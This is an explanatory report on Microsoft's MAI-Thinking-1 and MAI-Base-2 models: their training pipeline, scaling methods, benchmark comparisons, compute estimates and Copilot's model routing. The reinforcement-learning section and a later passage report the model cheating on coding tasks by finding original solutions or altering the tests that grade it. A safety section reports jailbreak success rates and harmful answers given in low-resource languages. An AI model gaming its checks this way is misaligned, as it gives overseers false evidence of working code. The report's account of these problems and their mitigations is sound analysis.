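On 2 June 2026, less than seven months after announcing its Superintelligence team, Microsoft introduced MAI-Thinking-1. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* describes it as the first reasoning model the company built without distilling or fine-tuning another developer's model. It has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active. In Microsoft's own tests, it came close to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-range model, but was behind the best models available.

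Its predecessor, MAI-1-preview, came out in August 2025, when the old contract with OpenAI still restricted Microsoft's research. Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* describes it as a mixture-of-experts model trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Çelebi (2025), in *Microsoft trained MAI-1 on 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs*, reported that it debuted in 13th place on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The models above it included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but also DeepSeek's R1, which was already seven months old, as CIO Insider noted.

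### The hill-climbing machine

Hill climbing means improving something by changing one part, keeping the change if the score goes up, and repeating. Microsoft's "hill-climbing machine" is everything it needs to improve AI models this way, including the data, training software, practice tasks and tests. Microsoft AI said in *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* that it was more excited about this system than about any single model. Huang (2026) went further in *Microsoft's Approach to LLM* and called the model "the byproduct".

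The difficulty is that nobody can afford to train a full-size model for every idea. Microsoft's solution was a "scaling ladder", a family of similar designs that runs from 365 million active parameters to about 35 billion. The technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), explains how researchers use it. They train the standard design at several small sizes and fit a curve to the results:

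*L = A × C^(−α) + E*

*L* is the loss and *C* the computing used. *E* is the error that would remain however long the training lasted, while *A* and *α* are numbers that make the curve fit. The researchers then train a changed design and use the curve to work out how much computing the standard one would have needed to reach the same loss:

*efficiency gain = computing the standard design would need ÷ computing the new design used*

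A gain of 1.3 means that the standard design would have needed 30% more computation to get the same result. The researchers repeat the comparison at larger sizes, because many improvements fade as models grow. They also measure the gain in training time. Putting experts in every layer, for example, gave a gain of 1.03 in computation but 0.82 in time, meaning that training was slower, so Microsoft put experts in every second layer. Its final design had a gain of 1.69 over the first version it had trained on Nvidia's GB200 chips.

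The team also learned that results from small models don't always hold for larger ones. In an earlier generation of models, it compared a training mixture with extra scientific text to one that was about half code. Small models trained on the science mixture were better at predicting scientific text, as expected. But when the team trained two models with 23 billion active parameters, the one trained on more code overtook the other about halfway through training. The researchers suspected two highly repetitive science sources, which made up 11.8% of the science mixture and 0.3% of the other. A larger model probably learned all it could from them before training ended. The team has since paid more attention to how each mixture performs as models grow.

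This system matters more to the 2027 goal than MAI-Thinking-1's scores, since Microsoft can reuse it for larger models. However, the science mixture shows why a method that works at one model size still needs testing at the next.

### How Microsoft trained it

The table shows the stages in order. A model's context length is the amount of text it can handle at once.

| Stage | Training material | What it added |
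|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 30 trillion tokens, with a context length of 16,384 | General knowledge and the ability to predict text and code |
| Mid-training, first phase | 3.4 trillion tokens, with a context length of 65,536 | More practice on science, mathematics and code, and on longer documents |
| Mid-training, second phase | 150 billion tokens, with a context length of 262,144 | The final context length, usually written as 256K |
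| Reinforcement learning | Problems, coding tasks and conversations | Three specialist models, for reasoning, for using tools, and for helpfulness and safety |
| Consolidation | Answers written by the three specialists | One model with all three sets of skills |
| Final reinforcement learning | Mostly conversations, with some science and coding | Safer answers, fewer unnecessary refusals and a better style |

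#### The base model

The first three stages produced the base model, MAI-Base-1. It has 78 layers, half of them with 512 experts each, and the router picks 8 of those experts for each token. In five out of every six layers, the model compares a token only with others within a window of 512 tokens, while in the sixth it compares the token with the whole text. Limiting the window in most layers means that long documents take much less computation to process.

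Code made up 55% of the pre-training text, science and mathematics 21%, and general web text 15%. The rest came from PDFs, books, journals and material in other languages. Microsoft started with 1.2 trillion pages in its main web crawl and, after removing duplicates and poor writing, kept only about 4.6 billion general pages in English, besides separate collections for subjects such as science and code. Good mathematical text was the scarcest material. Microsoft had about 300 billion tokens of it and used each one more than five times on average.

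Microsoft added no text generated by language models at this stage, and it used a detection model and manual checks to remove AI-written pages from its web data. Without that step, MAI-Base-1 could have learned from other companies' models by accident, because so much of their output is now online.

The main run used 8,192 GB200 chips, about half as many as MAI-1-preview used, but from a newer and much faster generation. Failures and slowdowns took up 51 hours, a tenth of the total, so this phase must have lasted about three weeks. The loss jumped several times early on but soon recovered, and nobody had to change the settings during the run. A run this steady is a good sign for a team that wants to train much larger models.

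Microsoft AI then compared how well MAI-Base-1 and other base models predicted text that none of them should have seen. It scored them in bits per byte, the average amount of information a model needs to reconstruct each byte of a text, so a lower score is better.

| Base model | Active / total parameters | Bits per byte on science | Bits per byte on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 billion / 685 billion | 0.415 | 0.408 |
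| Kimi K2 | 32 billion / 1 trillion | 0.404 | 0.385 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 35 billion / 1 trillion | 0.398 | 0.384 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion / 1.6 trillion | 0.394 | 0.379 |

The models ranked in the same order on two further tests, one of code and one of questions and answers. MAI-Base-1 beat models with similar numbers of active parameters and lost only to a bigger one, which is good evidence that Microsoft had learned to pre-train models of this size. But all the other models were open-weight. OpenAI and Anthropic don't give outsiders the access needed for this kind of test, so the results don't show how close MAI-Base-1 was to the base models behind GPT or Claude.

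#### Learning to reason

Most of what users would notice about MAI-Thinking-1 came from reinforcement learning. Microsoft started with a model that had not been trained on step-by-step reasoning written by other models, so the model had to learn to reason this way through trial and error.

For each problem, the model first makes 16 attempts. If between 5% and 80% of them succeed, it makes a full set of 128. Each attempt receives a reward, and the training software compares it with the others:

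*advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards*

Suppose that 32 of the 128 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If every attempt had the same result, there would be nothing to compare, so Microsoft discards a problem if fewer than 10% or more than 80% of the full set of attempts succeed.

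The reward also includes a small penalty for length, which is stronger on easy problems, so the model learns to answer simple questions briefly but can still work at length on hard ones. Microsoft first limited attempts to 8,000 tokens, then repeatedly doubled the limit until it reached 128,000.

These runs lasted thousands of steps and were often unstable. A model can settle on one approach too early and stop exploring, or its choices can become so random that it stops making sense. Microsoft added a control that automatically allows larger changes when the model's choices become too uniform and restricts them when the choices become too varied. The company also capped the effect of extreme changes in probability, which had caused sudden failures.

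When a run did collapse, the team collected about a million successful solutions from before the failure and trained a fresh copy of the mid-trained model on them. Microsoft AI calls this self-distillation. The team also used it whenever it had a better base model, so that new versions did not have to learn to reason from scratch. Microsoft's policy allows this because the teacher and student are both its own models.

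Microsoft trained the reasoning specialist on more than 5 million problems from sources such as textbooks, academic papers and competitions. To create tasks for the coding specialist, it started with 102 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to software projects on GitHub. About 4.9 million were suitable and linked to a reported problem. Microsoft then used an AI agent to try to rebuild each project as it had been before the change, and 265,617 of the results passed every check. In each task, the model had to fix the reported problem without breaking anything that already worked.

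Some of the model's attempts also cheated, either by looking for the original solution on the internet or in the project's stored history, or by changing the tests that would grade them. Microsoft restricted internet access, deleted the later history, and kept the final tests hidden until grading, but it acknowledged that some kinds of tampering are hard to prevent. If Microsoft had missed many such cases, the model would have learned to get good marks for code that didn't work.

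The third specialist's rewards came partly from a model trained on human preferences and partly from other AI judges. In safety cases, an answer that broke Microsoft's rules got the lowest possible reward, however well written it was. This was necessary because the preference model alone often scored unsafe answers too high. In one check, it gave 88% of the rule-breaking answers at least 3 out of 5.

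The largest job used 4,864 Nvidia GB300 chips. Of these, 4,096 generated attempts and the other 768 updated the model.

### Why Microsoft did not distil

Microsoft could have avoided much of this work by training its model on reasoning generated by a stronger one, such as OpenAI's. Most companies can only pay for answers from OpenAI's models, but Microsoft has a licence that covers the models' weights. It therefore gave up more by refusing to use them than most of its competitors would have.

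Microsoft AI accepted that distillation is faster but argued that a distilled model remains tied to its teacher's design choices and "struggles to adapt to new situations". This may be true, but the experiments in the technical report mostly compare ways of training Microsoft's own models, so they offer little evidence about how a distilled version would have performed. Distillation also doesn't seem to hurt benchmark scores much. Semafor attributed some of DeepSeek's progress to the method, and DeepSeek's V4 model scored higher than MAI-Thinking-1 on every test for which Microsoft listed results for both.

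The case for independence is stronger. A model distilled from OpenAI's could have fallen under the computing threshold in the October 2025 contract, and its future might have been uncertain after the licence ends in 2032. Microsoft can keep, change and sell MAI-Thinking-1 without settling either question.

Training on the output of another company's models instead would have brought a different legal risk. AI developers commonly forbid customers to use their output to train competing models, and a business that buys a distilled model may worry about inheriting a dispute. Microsoft hopes to sell to cautious customers, such as banks and hospitals, that are willing to pay for a model with clear origins.

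But even without distillation, the training data carries legal risk. An earlier version of the launch announcement, reposted in TechFeed's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1*, described the data as "commercially licensed". The current version calls it "clean, traceable and enterprise-grade", and Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* describes it as "appropriately licensed". According to the technical report, Microsoft licensed some of the material but took much of the rest from the public web and from public code on GitHub. Its web crawler respected site owners' instructions about what it could collect. Following those instructions is not the same as having every author's permission, so copyright holders could still object.

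The policy also allows some help from outside models. Microsoft used small Qwen models, developed by the Chinese company Alibaba, to find near-duplicate documents and to judge the quality of web pages about code. It also adopted OpenAI's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because it fitted Microsoft's existing tools, although Microsoft's own versions had sometimes worked slightly better. The Qwen models helped select text that people had written. None of this is distillation in the usual sense, which trains a model to imitate text generated by a teacher model.

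### How good was it?

Microsoft published its model's results beside scores that other developers had reported for their own models. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed correctly, and a dash means Microsoft listed no score.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
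| AIME 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | – | – | – |
| AIME 2026 | 94.5 | – | – | – | 96.4 | – |
| HMMT February 2026 (another mathematics contest) | 84.9 | – | – | – | 92.7 | 95.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.5 | 90.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming contests) | 87.7 | – | – | – | 89.6 | 93.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | – | 80.2 | 80.6 |
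| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 52.8 | – | 53.4 | 57.7 | 58.6 | 55.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work by typed commands) | 46.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 66.7 | 67.9 |

MAI-Thinking-1 beat only one of these rivals, Sonnet 4.6, and only on AIME 2025. The margin was 1.4 percentage points, less than half a question on the 30-question exam. MAI-Thinking-1 matched or clearly beat an older model, DeepSeek V3.2 from late 2025, on most of the tests they shared.

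In its launch announcement, Microsoft emphasised that MAI-Thinking-1 was "toe-to-toe" with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. That is fair for this benchmark, where their scores differed by 0.6 points, or about 4 of the 731 tasks. But this was MAI-Thinking-1's best result against Opus. It trailed by 7 points on the other software benchmark and by 19 on Terminal-Bench, for which Microsoft had not specifically trained it.

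Microsoft AI also ranked the model among the strongest of similar size. Kimi K2.6 is the obvious rival, since K2.5, the model Cursor built on, has almost the same number of parameters as MAI-Thinking-1. Kimi K2.6 scored higher on all seven tests the two had in common. The comparisons are not exact, because each company chooses its own test settings and software, but the differences on Terminal-Bench and HMMT are probably too large for those choices to explain.

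Two newer rivals, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were already available in May, when Cursor compared its own model with them. MAI-Thinking-1 was therefore probably further behind the frontier than Microsoft's table suggests.

Other developers had not published results for many of the broader tests, so Microsoft ran 14 of them on Sonnet 4.6, using that model's highest reasoning setting. MAI-Thinking-1 scored higher on four, the same on three and lower on seven. It did best against Sonnet at following precise instructions, scoring 69 to Sonnet's 50. It trailed most, by 6 points each, at tracing connections through long texts and answering specialist medical questions. Overall, "comparable with Sonnet 4.6" is a reasonable description, though Sonnet is slightly ahead.

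#### The comparison by human raters

Microsoft also tested which model people preferred. It worked with Surge AI, a company that supplies trained raters, on a blind comparison using 1,276 English tasks. Some tasks came from experts and others from real conversations with Copilot. About 30% had more than one turn. The raters checked each answer for problems such as factual errors, missing content and poor style, then rated their preference between the two answers on a seven-point scale from −1.5 to 1.5.

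| | Against Sonnet 4.6 | Against Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 won | 49% | 43% |
| Tied | 6% | 5% |
| MAI-Thinking-1 lost | 45% | 52% |
| Average preference | 0.07 ± 0.06 | −0.07 ± 0.06 |

Raters slightly preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet, by an average barely outside the margin of error. They preferred it mainly for its concision and tone, and rated the two about equal on accuracy, completeness and following instructions. Microsoft had also trained the model's style partly on Copilot conversations, and some of the test consisted of the same kind of request. The comparison excluded tasks that needed coding environments or other tools, where MAI-Thinking-1 was furthest behind.

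#### Safety tests

MAI-Thinking-1 resisted attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers about as well as Sonnet and Opus. The simplest tricks worked 4% of the time and the most sophisticated 27%. Outside testers and a separate Microsoft team found that it sometimes answered requests in languages such as Yoruba and Khmer that it reliably refused in English. Further training closed much of that gap. Neither group ran structured tests of whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as by making a weapon. Those tests become more important as Microsoft's models approach the frontier.

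### What it meant for the 2027 goal

MAI-Thinking-1 did not meet the first test of Microsoft's goal, parity on general benchmarks. It was a competitive mid-sized model, but the leading American models and the best open-weight Chinese models outperformed it on most measures. In June, customers had to apply for access. Microsoft announced a public preview in August.

It was much stronger evidence on the third test, the ability to train at the largest scale without help. Microsoft had taken a model from raw text to finished product with its own data pipeline and training software, and had kept thousands of chips working together for weeks. Ten months earlier, its best model had ranked 13th. But at 1 trillion parameters, the new model was only about a tenth the size of the largest models some labs were building by then, and Microsoft still had to show that its methods would work on a larger one.

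## MAI-Base-2, the larger model of October 2026

On 15 October 2026, Microsoft announced that it had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2, the base model for its next generation of AI. MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 times as many parameters as MAI-Base-1, the base model for MAI-Thinking-1, and took nearly four times as much computing power to train. Suleyman told staff the same day that it was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6. By early December, Microsoft had not released a general-purpose model built on it.

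### What changed since MAI-Base-1

Microsoft AI (2026) announced the new model in *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI*. The table compares it with the previous one.

| | MAI-Base-1 | MAI-Base-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 35 billion | 80 billion |
| Pre-training data | 30 trillion tokens | 50 trillion tokens |
| Share of images | None listed | 18% |
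| Layers with experts | Every second layer | Every layer |
| Nvidia GB200 chips | 8,192 | 16,000 |
| Length of the main run | About three weeks | 38 days |

The images came to about 9 trillion tokens. Developers usually turn a picture into tokens by cutting it into small patches and converting each patch into numbers. The other 41 trillion tokens were over a third more than MAI-Base-1's total. Suleyman's April goal included models that can take in images, and a model trained on images throughout pre-training doesn't have to learn this skill later.

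With MAI-Base-1, putting experts in every layer had made training too slow. Experts sit on different chips, so if the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the other chips have to wait. For MAI-Base-2, Microsoft improved how it managed memory and shared the work among experts. This raised the share of the chips' capacity that the expert layers used from 24% to 35%, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. Those layers could do about 46% more work in the same time, which made it practical to use experts throughout the model.

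Microsoft also adopted Muon, a newer alternative to the widely used optimiser AdamW. An optimiser sets how much each parameter changes after the model processes a batch of data. AdamW calculates each parameter's change separately. Muon adjusts a whole grid of parameters together and evens out the changes, so that a few strong patterns in the data don't dominate. This can make training steadier and more efficient. But the parts of a grid may be on different chips, so Microsoft had to modify Muon to limit the traffic between chips.

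### How much computing the run took

The usual estimate multiplies the active parameters by the training tokens and by six:

*6 × 80 billion × 50 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations*

The same method gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ for MAI-Base-1's main run, so Microsoft used about 3.8 times as much computing for the new model. By Microsoft's own measurements, MAI-Base-2 also used computing 6.3 to 12.7 times as efficiently as MAI-Base-1, depending on the test. If those gains hold at full size, Microsoft would have needed 24 to 48 times MAI-Base-1's computing to match the new model with its old methods. Better methods would then have contributed more to the improvement than extra computing did.

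Dividing the total by the number of chips and the length of the run gives the average speed of each chip:

*2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (16,000 chips × 38 days × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁴*

This is about 460 trillion calculations a second. Nvidia rates each GB200 chip at about 2,500 trillion a second with 16-bit numbers, and twice that with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Microsoft averaged about 18% of the rated 16-bit speed, or 9% of the rated 8-bit speed.

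Those percentages are low partly because the rated speed is what a chip would reach if it never had to wait for data. They are lower than the 35% for the expert layers because they cover the whole run, including the other layers, communication between chips and any interruptions. The estimate also leaves out some of the work, such as comparing tokens in long texts, so it somewhat understates how busy the chips were.

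MAI-Base-1 averaged roughly 420 trillion calculations a second per chip. Adding chips often slows each one, because more of them must exchange results and wait for the slowest. Microsoft nearly doubled the number of chips and seems to have lost no speed per chip, which is encouraging for even larger runs.

Less is known about where Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2. According to *MAI-1*, a page of technical notes, Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on a single high-speed network, probably at Microsoft AI's supercomputer in Arizona. MAI-Base-2 needed about twice as many chips, enough to fill around 220 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

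The final run was probably a small part of Microsoft's spending on the model. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the AI startup Magic, gives a rough guide to the price. Magic spent about $4 million on a run with around five times the computing of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ calculations, so at Magic's price per calculation, the final run of MAI-Base-2 would have cost around $60 million. Microsoft spent $115.95 billion on capital projects in the year to June 2026, according to Ehsan's *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (2026). The larger expenses are having the chips available, the staff, and the many experiments that come before a final run.

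#### How it compares with the largest runs

Estimates of the largest training runs differ by more than a factor of ten. *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the largest of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ calculations and suggested that one of them probably produced Anthropic's Mythos 5. That would be 54 times as many calculations as were used to train MAI-Base-2.

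However, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December that people often overestimate how much computing its models need. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ calculations each, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish said these included models that had advanced the frontier.

McCandlish is in a much better position to know, although "most" allows for an exception. Training MAI-Base-2 took about a quarter of 10²⁶ calculations, so it was probably comparable in scale to some Claude models released that year. Microsoft may therefore be much closer to training at the largest scale than the outside estimate suggests.

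### The comparison with DeepSeek

Suleyman told staff that MAI-Base-2 needed a twelfth of the computing that DeepSeek's model did, which is roughly the best result in the range Microsoft gave publicly. MAI-Base-2 needed between 4.2 and 12.3 times fewer calculations than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base to reach comparable results on several tests, Le Monde Informatique reported.

He cannot have meant that Microsoft's whole training run used a twelfth as much computation as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek would then have used about 2.9 × 10²⁶ calculations. Its model has 49 billion active parameters, according to its technical report, so training it would have taken nearly 1,000 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many as Microsoft used.

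Magic's figures imply a much smaller total for DeepSeek's run, about 8 × 10²⁴ calculations. The startup matched the DeepSeek model with about half of GPT-3's computing, and put that at roughly a fiftieth of what DeepSeek had used. By this estimate, MAI-Base-2's run was about three times larger than DeepSeek's.

The claim makes sense as a comparison of the computing needed to reach the same prediction error:

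*advantage = computing DeepSeek used ÷ computing Microsoft's method needs to match its error*

If DeepSeek's model took 8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, Microsoft's method would need between 0.65 × 10²⁴ and 1.9 × 10²⁴ to match it, or 3% to 8% of what Microsoft used for MAI-Base-2. The rest went into training a better model than DeepSeek's. MAI-Base-2 beat every open-weight model in Microsoft's tests, including ones from the Kimi, Qwen and MiMo families.

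The figures are consistent with Microsoft's results in June. MAI-Base-1 took a little less computing than Magic's figures imply for DeepSeek V4 Pro and predicted text slightly less well, so the two were about equally efficient. A model several times more efficient than MAI-Base-1 should therefore have a similar advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro. Muon is unlikely to account for this advantage, because DeepSeek used it too.

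The size of the advantage depends heavily on the text used for testing. Magic's advantage over DeepSeek was 48 times on private code, 45 times on research papers and 127 times on mathematical reasoning. A developer will tend to look more efficient if its training data resembles the test. Magic's results show that a startup with far fewer chips could also beat DeepSeek's efficiency by a wide margin, though they don't show that its methods are better than Microsoft's, because the two companies used different tests. Beating DeepSeek's efficiency is good evidence of progress, but it doesn't place Microsoft among the leading labs.

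### The comparison with OpenAI

Suleyman also told staff that MAI-Base-2 was better than Spud, the OpenAI base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and had taken a quarter of the computing, according to a Business Insider report summarised by 凤凰网科技. Sol was then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model for the hardest work. The tests measured how well each model recognised and predicted patterns in information, so they did not show whether MAI-Base-2 could write better software or answer questions more accurately.

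#### What Microsoft could see

Outsiders cannot normally make this comparison because OpenAI does not give them the necessary access, but Microsoft's licence covers OpenAI's model weights and some of its confidential methods.

Suleyman told staff that the comparison was private and drew on technical information Microsoft had about OpenAI's models. That access makes the claim more credible than a similar one from a company without it, but outsiders cannot repeat a private test. Suleyman also had reason to praise the work of the employees he was addressing, though Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI and has little to gain by making OpenAI's models look bad. Microsoft declined to comment on the remarks, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

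Unlike the DeepSeek figure, Suleyman's "quarter" appears to refer to the computing used for the two complete runs. If so, OpenAI's run took about 10²⁶ calculations. The LessWrong essay suggested that GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 might have taken 1.3 × 10²⁷, about 13 times as much. Suleyman's figure fits much better with what McCandlish said about Claude.

The comparison also favoured Microsoft's newer model. OpenAI reportedly finished pre-training Spud in March 2026, according to mtslive's *The Sol Also Rises*, about six months before Microsoft finished MAI-Base-2, which left time for researchers to find better methods. OpenAI also had to make its models small enough to run on very fast chips from Cerebras. A developer with such a limit may train a smaller model for longer, which uses more computing during training but makes the finished model cheaper and faster to run. Some of Microsoft's advantage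 in training could therefore come from choosing a model that is more expensive to use.

#### The public score

A public comparison followed in November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers share a standard measure of their pre-training progress so that labs could use it in setting common safety limits. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −log p(correct token), so a lower score is better.

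On the same day, Suleyman published scores for both of Microsoft's base models on OpenAI's test data, with OpenAI's permission. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) lists them alongside OpenAI's scores. The last column converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
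|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-Base-1 | 0.878 | 42% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| An OpenAI model that made mathematical breakthroughs | About 0.76 | 47% |

Suleyman now described MAI-Base-2 as "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, a weaker claim than the "better" he had used with staff. The two statements may refer to different tests. A model can be ahead on one collection of text and slightly behind on another, particularly if its training data had a different mix of code, science and web pages. His statements suggest that the two models are close, but they don't establish which is better.

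Microsoft still used OpenAI's tokenizer, which makes these scores easier to compare. Different tokenizers can split the same passage into different numbers of tokens, which changes the average error per token even if two models predict the passage equally well. To compare labs with different tokenizers, Suleyman suggested bits per byte, the measure in Microsoft's June report.

Microsoft still had to catch up with OpenAI's newer models. The gap between MAI-Base-2 and the 0.76 model was about 7%, similar to the improvement from MAI-Base-1 to MAI-Base-2. Even small gains at this level can take much more computing. When Magic used ten times as much computing in its largest runs, its error fell by about 4% on code and 6% on research papers. With the same methods, Microsoft might need around ten times as much computing to close the gap, though this estimate is very rough because the test data and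 models differ.

OpenAI had also replaced GPT-5.6 in its products. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) dates the model family to 9 July. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol* now recommends the newer GPT-6 Sol. By 22 November, OpenAI was reporting scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model.

If OpenAI finished Spud in March and Microsoft reached about the same standard with MAI-Base-2 in September, Microsoft was roughly six months behind on base models. In December, Suleyman put the gap at two or perhaps three months. His estimate may have covered other kinds of progress, such as post-training or the models used in products, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

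### Why a good base model is not enough

To work as an agent, a model has to plan a task, use tools, detect errors and stop at the right point. Small error rates matter more over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step job without a mistake about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning can reduce such errors and teach the model to correct those it still makes.

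In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, similarly objected to using pre-training error alone to track progress, because it does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's older models show how large the effect of post-training can be. GPT-4o and o1, an early reasoning model, had nearly the same pre-training error, but Anthropic scored GPT-4o at 127 and o1 at 142.5 on its internal scale of overall ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a better base model than o3, another reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Post-training therefore accounts for the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1, which is larger than the 10-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

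In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) concluded from OpenAI's chart that the company's pre-training improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of the progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. The blogger cautioned that OpenAI had used only a small amount of test data, and that the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have affected the older scores.

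Microsoft had already seen that a better base model doesn't guarantee a better finished model. MAI-Base-1 was slightly better than Kimi K2's base model, but the finished Kimi K2.6 beat MAI-Thinking-1. Moonshot may have improved its base model in the meantime, but post-training probably explains much of the difference.

A better base still helps, as Cursor's experiments suggested. Kaplan considers pre-training error useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after that stage. OpenAI's recent progress also suggests that a better base helps, since its pre-training has improved sharply from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. Microsoft needs both, and its starting point is now much stronger than it was for MAI-Thinking-1.

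Microsoft can also reuse much of its post-training system, including self-distillation and its practice problems. But many of those problems will be too easy for a stronger model, so the company will need harder ones.

More training also creates more chances to reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic found evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning contributed to recent incidents involving its models. MAI-Thinking-1 sometimes cheated on its coding tasks, and a more capable successor may find new ways to do so.

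### The finished model and MAI-Base-3

In October Microsoft said that MAI-Base-2 was "currently undergoing post-training". It planned to license the weights to "trusted partners" through Foundry, which would let selected customers work with the model more directly than through an API. Ehsan noted that Microsoft had given no release date, price or public benchmark results.

On 17 November, Microsoft released seven more models for jobs such as coding, cybersecurity and making images, according to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). Its general reasoning model was still MAI-Thinking-1. A finished model based on MAI-Base-2 might be close to release by early December, but no public results showed how well it could reason or work as an agent.

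Microsoft does not appear to have published the size, training data or release date of MAI-Base-3, the next model in the series. Training it with 10²⁶ calculations, roughly what Suleyman's remarks imply for Spud, would require about 67,000 GB200 chips for 38 days at the speed Microsoft achieved with MAI-Base-2. With the same 16,000 chips, the run would take a little over five months. Newer chips or better use of the existing ones could shorten that, and more efficient training methods could make such a large run unnecessary.

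MAI-Base-3 will probably have to compete with models that are already well advanced. By November 2026, OpenAI had an unreleased model and Anthropic had three. 机器之心 reported that the newest of Anthropic's three had a much lower pre-training error than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

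## Replacing partners' models in Copilot and Azure

Microsoft was putting smaller models of its own into its products while MAI-Base-2 was still in post-training. By July 2026 it had moved some Excel and Outlook requests to MAI models, and in November it released MAI Code 2, a coding model priced well below its partners' models. But OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's work in July, and in October Microsoft was on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year.

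### From one supplier to several

Copilot originally used only OpenAI's models. In the summer of 2025, customers complained that it was buggy and not good enough at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, then a Microsoft president and now head of Office and Copilot, proposed paying Anthropic for its models. "At the time, that was heresy," he later told The Information (summarised by Parekh, 2026, in *Microsoft's Copilot evolving to 'a Costco of AI'*).

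The main objection was the price, because Microsoft could use OpenAI's models at no extra charge. Its commercial chief, Judson Althoff, resisted paying for a competitor's. Lamanna won Nadella over with demonstrations in which Anthropic's models were better at the mathematics in Excel and made better-looking slides. He also thought "model monogamy", or building Copilot around one developer's models for too long, was dangerous because the product would come to depend on their quirks.

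Microsoft added Anthropic's models to Office in September 2025. Copilot now uses models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, sometimes on the same job. In its Researcher tool, for example, Claude can check work done by an OpenAI model. Copilot had more than 30 million corporate users by October 2026, over twice as many as at the start of the year, though better models are only one possible reason. At that number of users, $2 billion a year for Anthropic comes to about $67 per user.

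The balance has since shifted back towards OpenAI. Copilot's agent mode, which has models reason for longer about tasks in Office, can use models from either OpenAI or Anthropic. Parekh reported that as OpenAI's models caught up with Anthropic's during 2026, Lamanna had agent mode rely more on OpenAI's because Microsoft can run them for free.

### How a router chooses a model

Most Office users leave Copilot in "auto" mode, in which a router picks the model. Microsoft built the router around a language model of its own, and its rule is to choose the cheapest model that can do the job without a loss of quality. A simple router of this kind could work as follows:

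1. Identify the task, such as summarising an email or rebuilding a financial forecast.
2. Estimate how likely each model is to do it well, based on how the models handled similar requests.
3. Rule out any model that is too slow, can't take in enough text or would process the data in a country the customer doesn't allow.
4. Pick the cheapest of the models that are likely enough to succeed.

The email summary would probably go to a small model, since nearly every model can write one and the user wants it quickly. The forecast might go to Claude or GPT, because one wrong formula could spoil the whole spreadsheet and the user can wait a few minutes.

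The router must also be cheap and fast, or it would use up the savings. Nadella has argued that specialised decision models can choose among a few possible outcomes in milliseconds and at lower cost than a large language model, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Chief Says Future Models May Reach 1,000 Times Current Compute* (2026). Microsoft and some of its customers already use them to decide whether a job needs AI and how much computing it should get.

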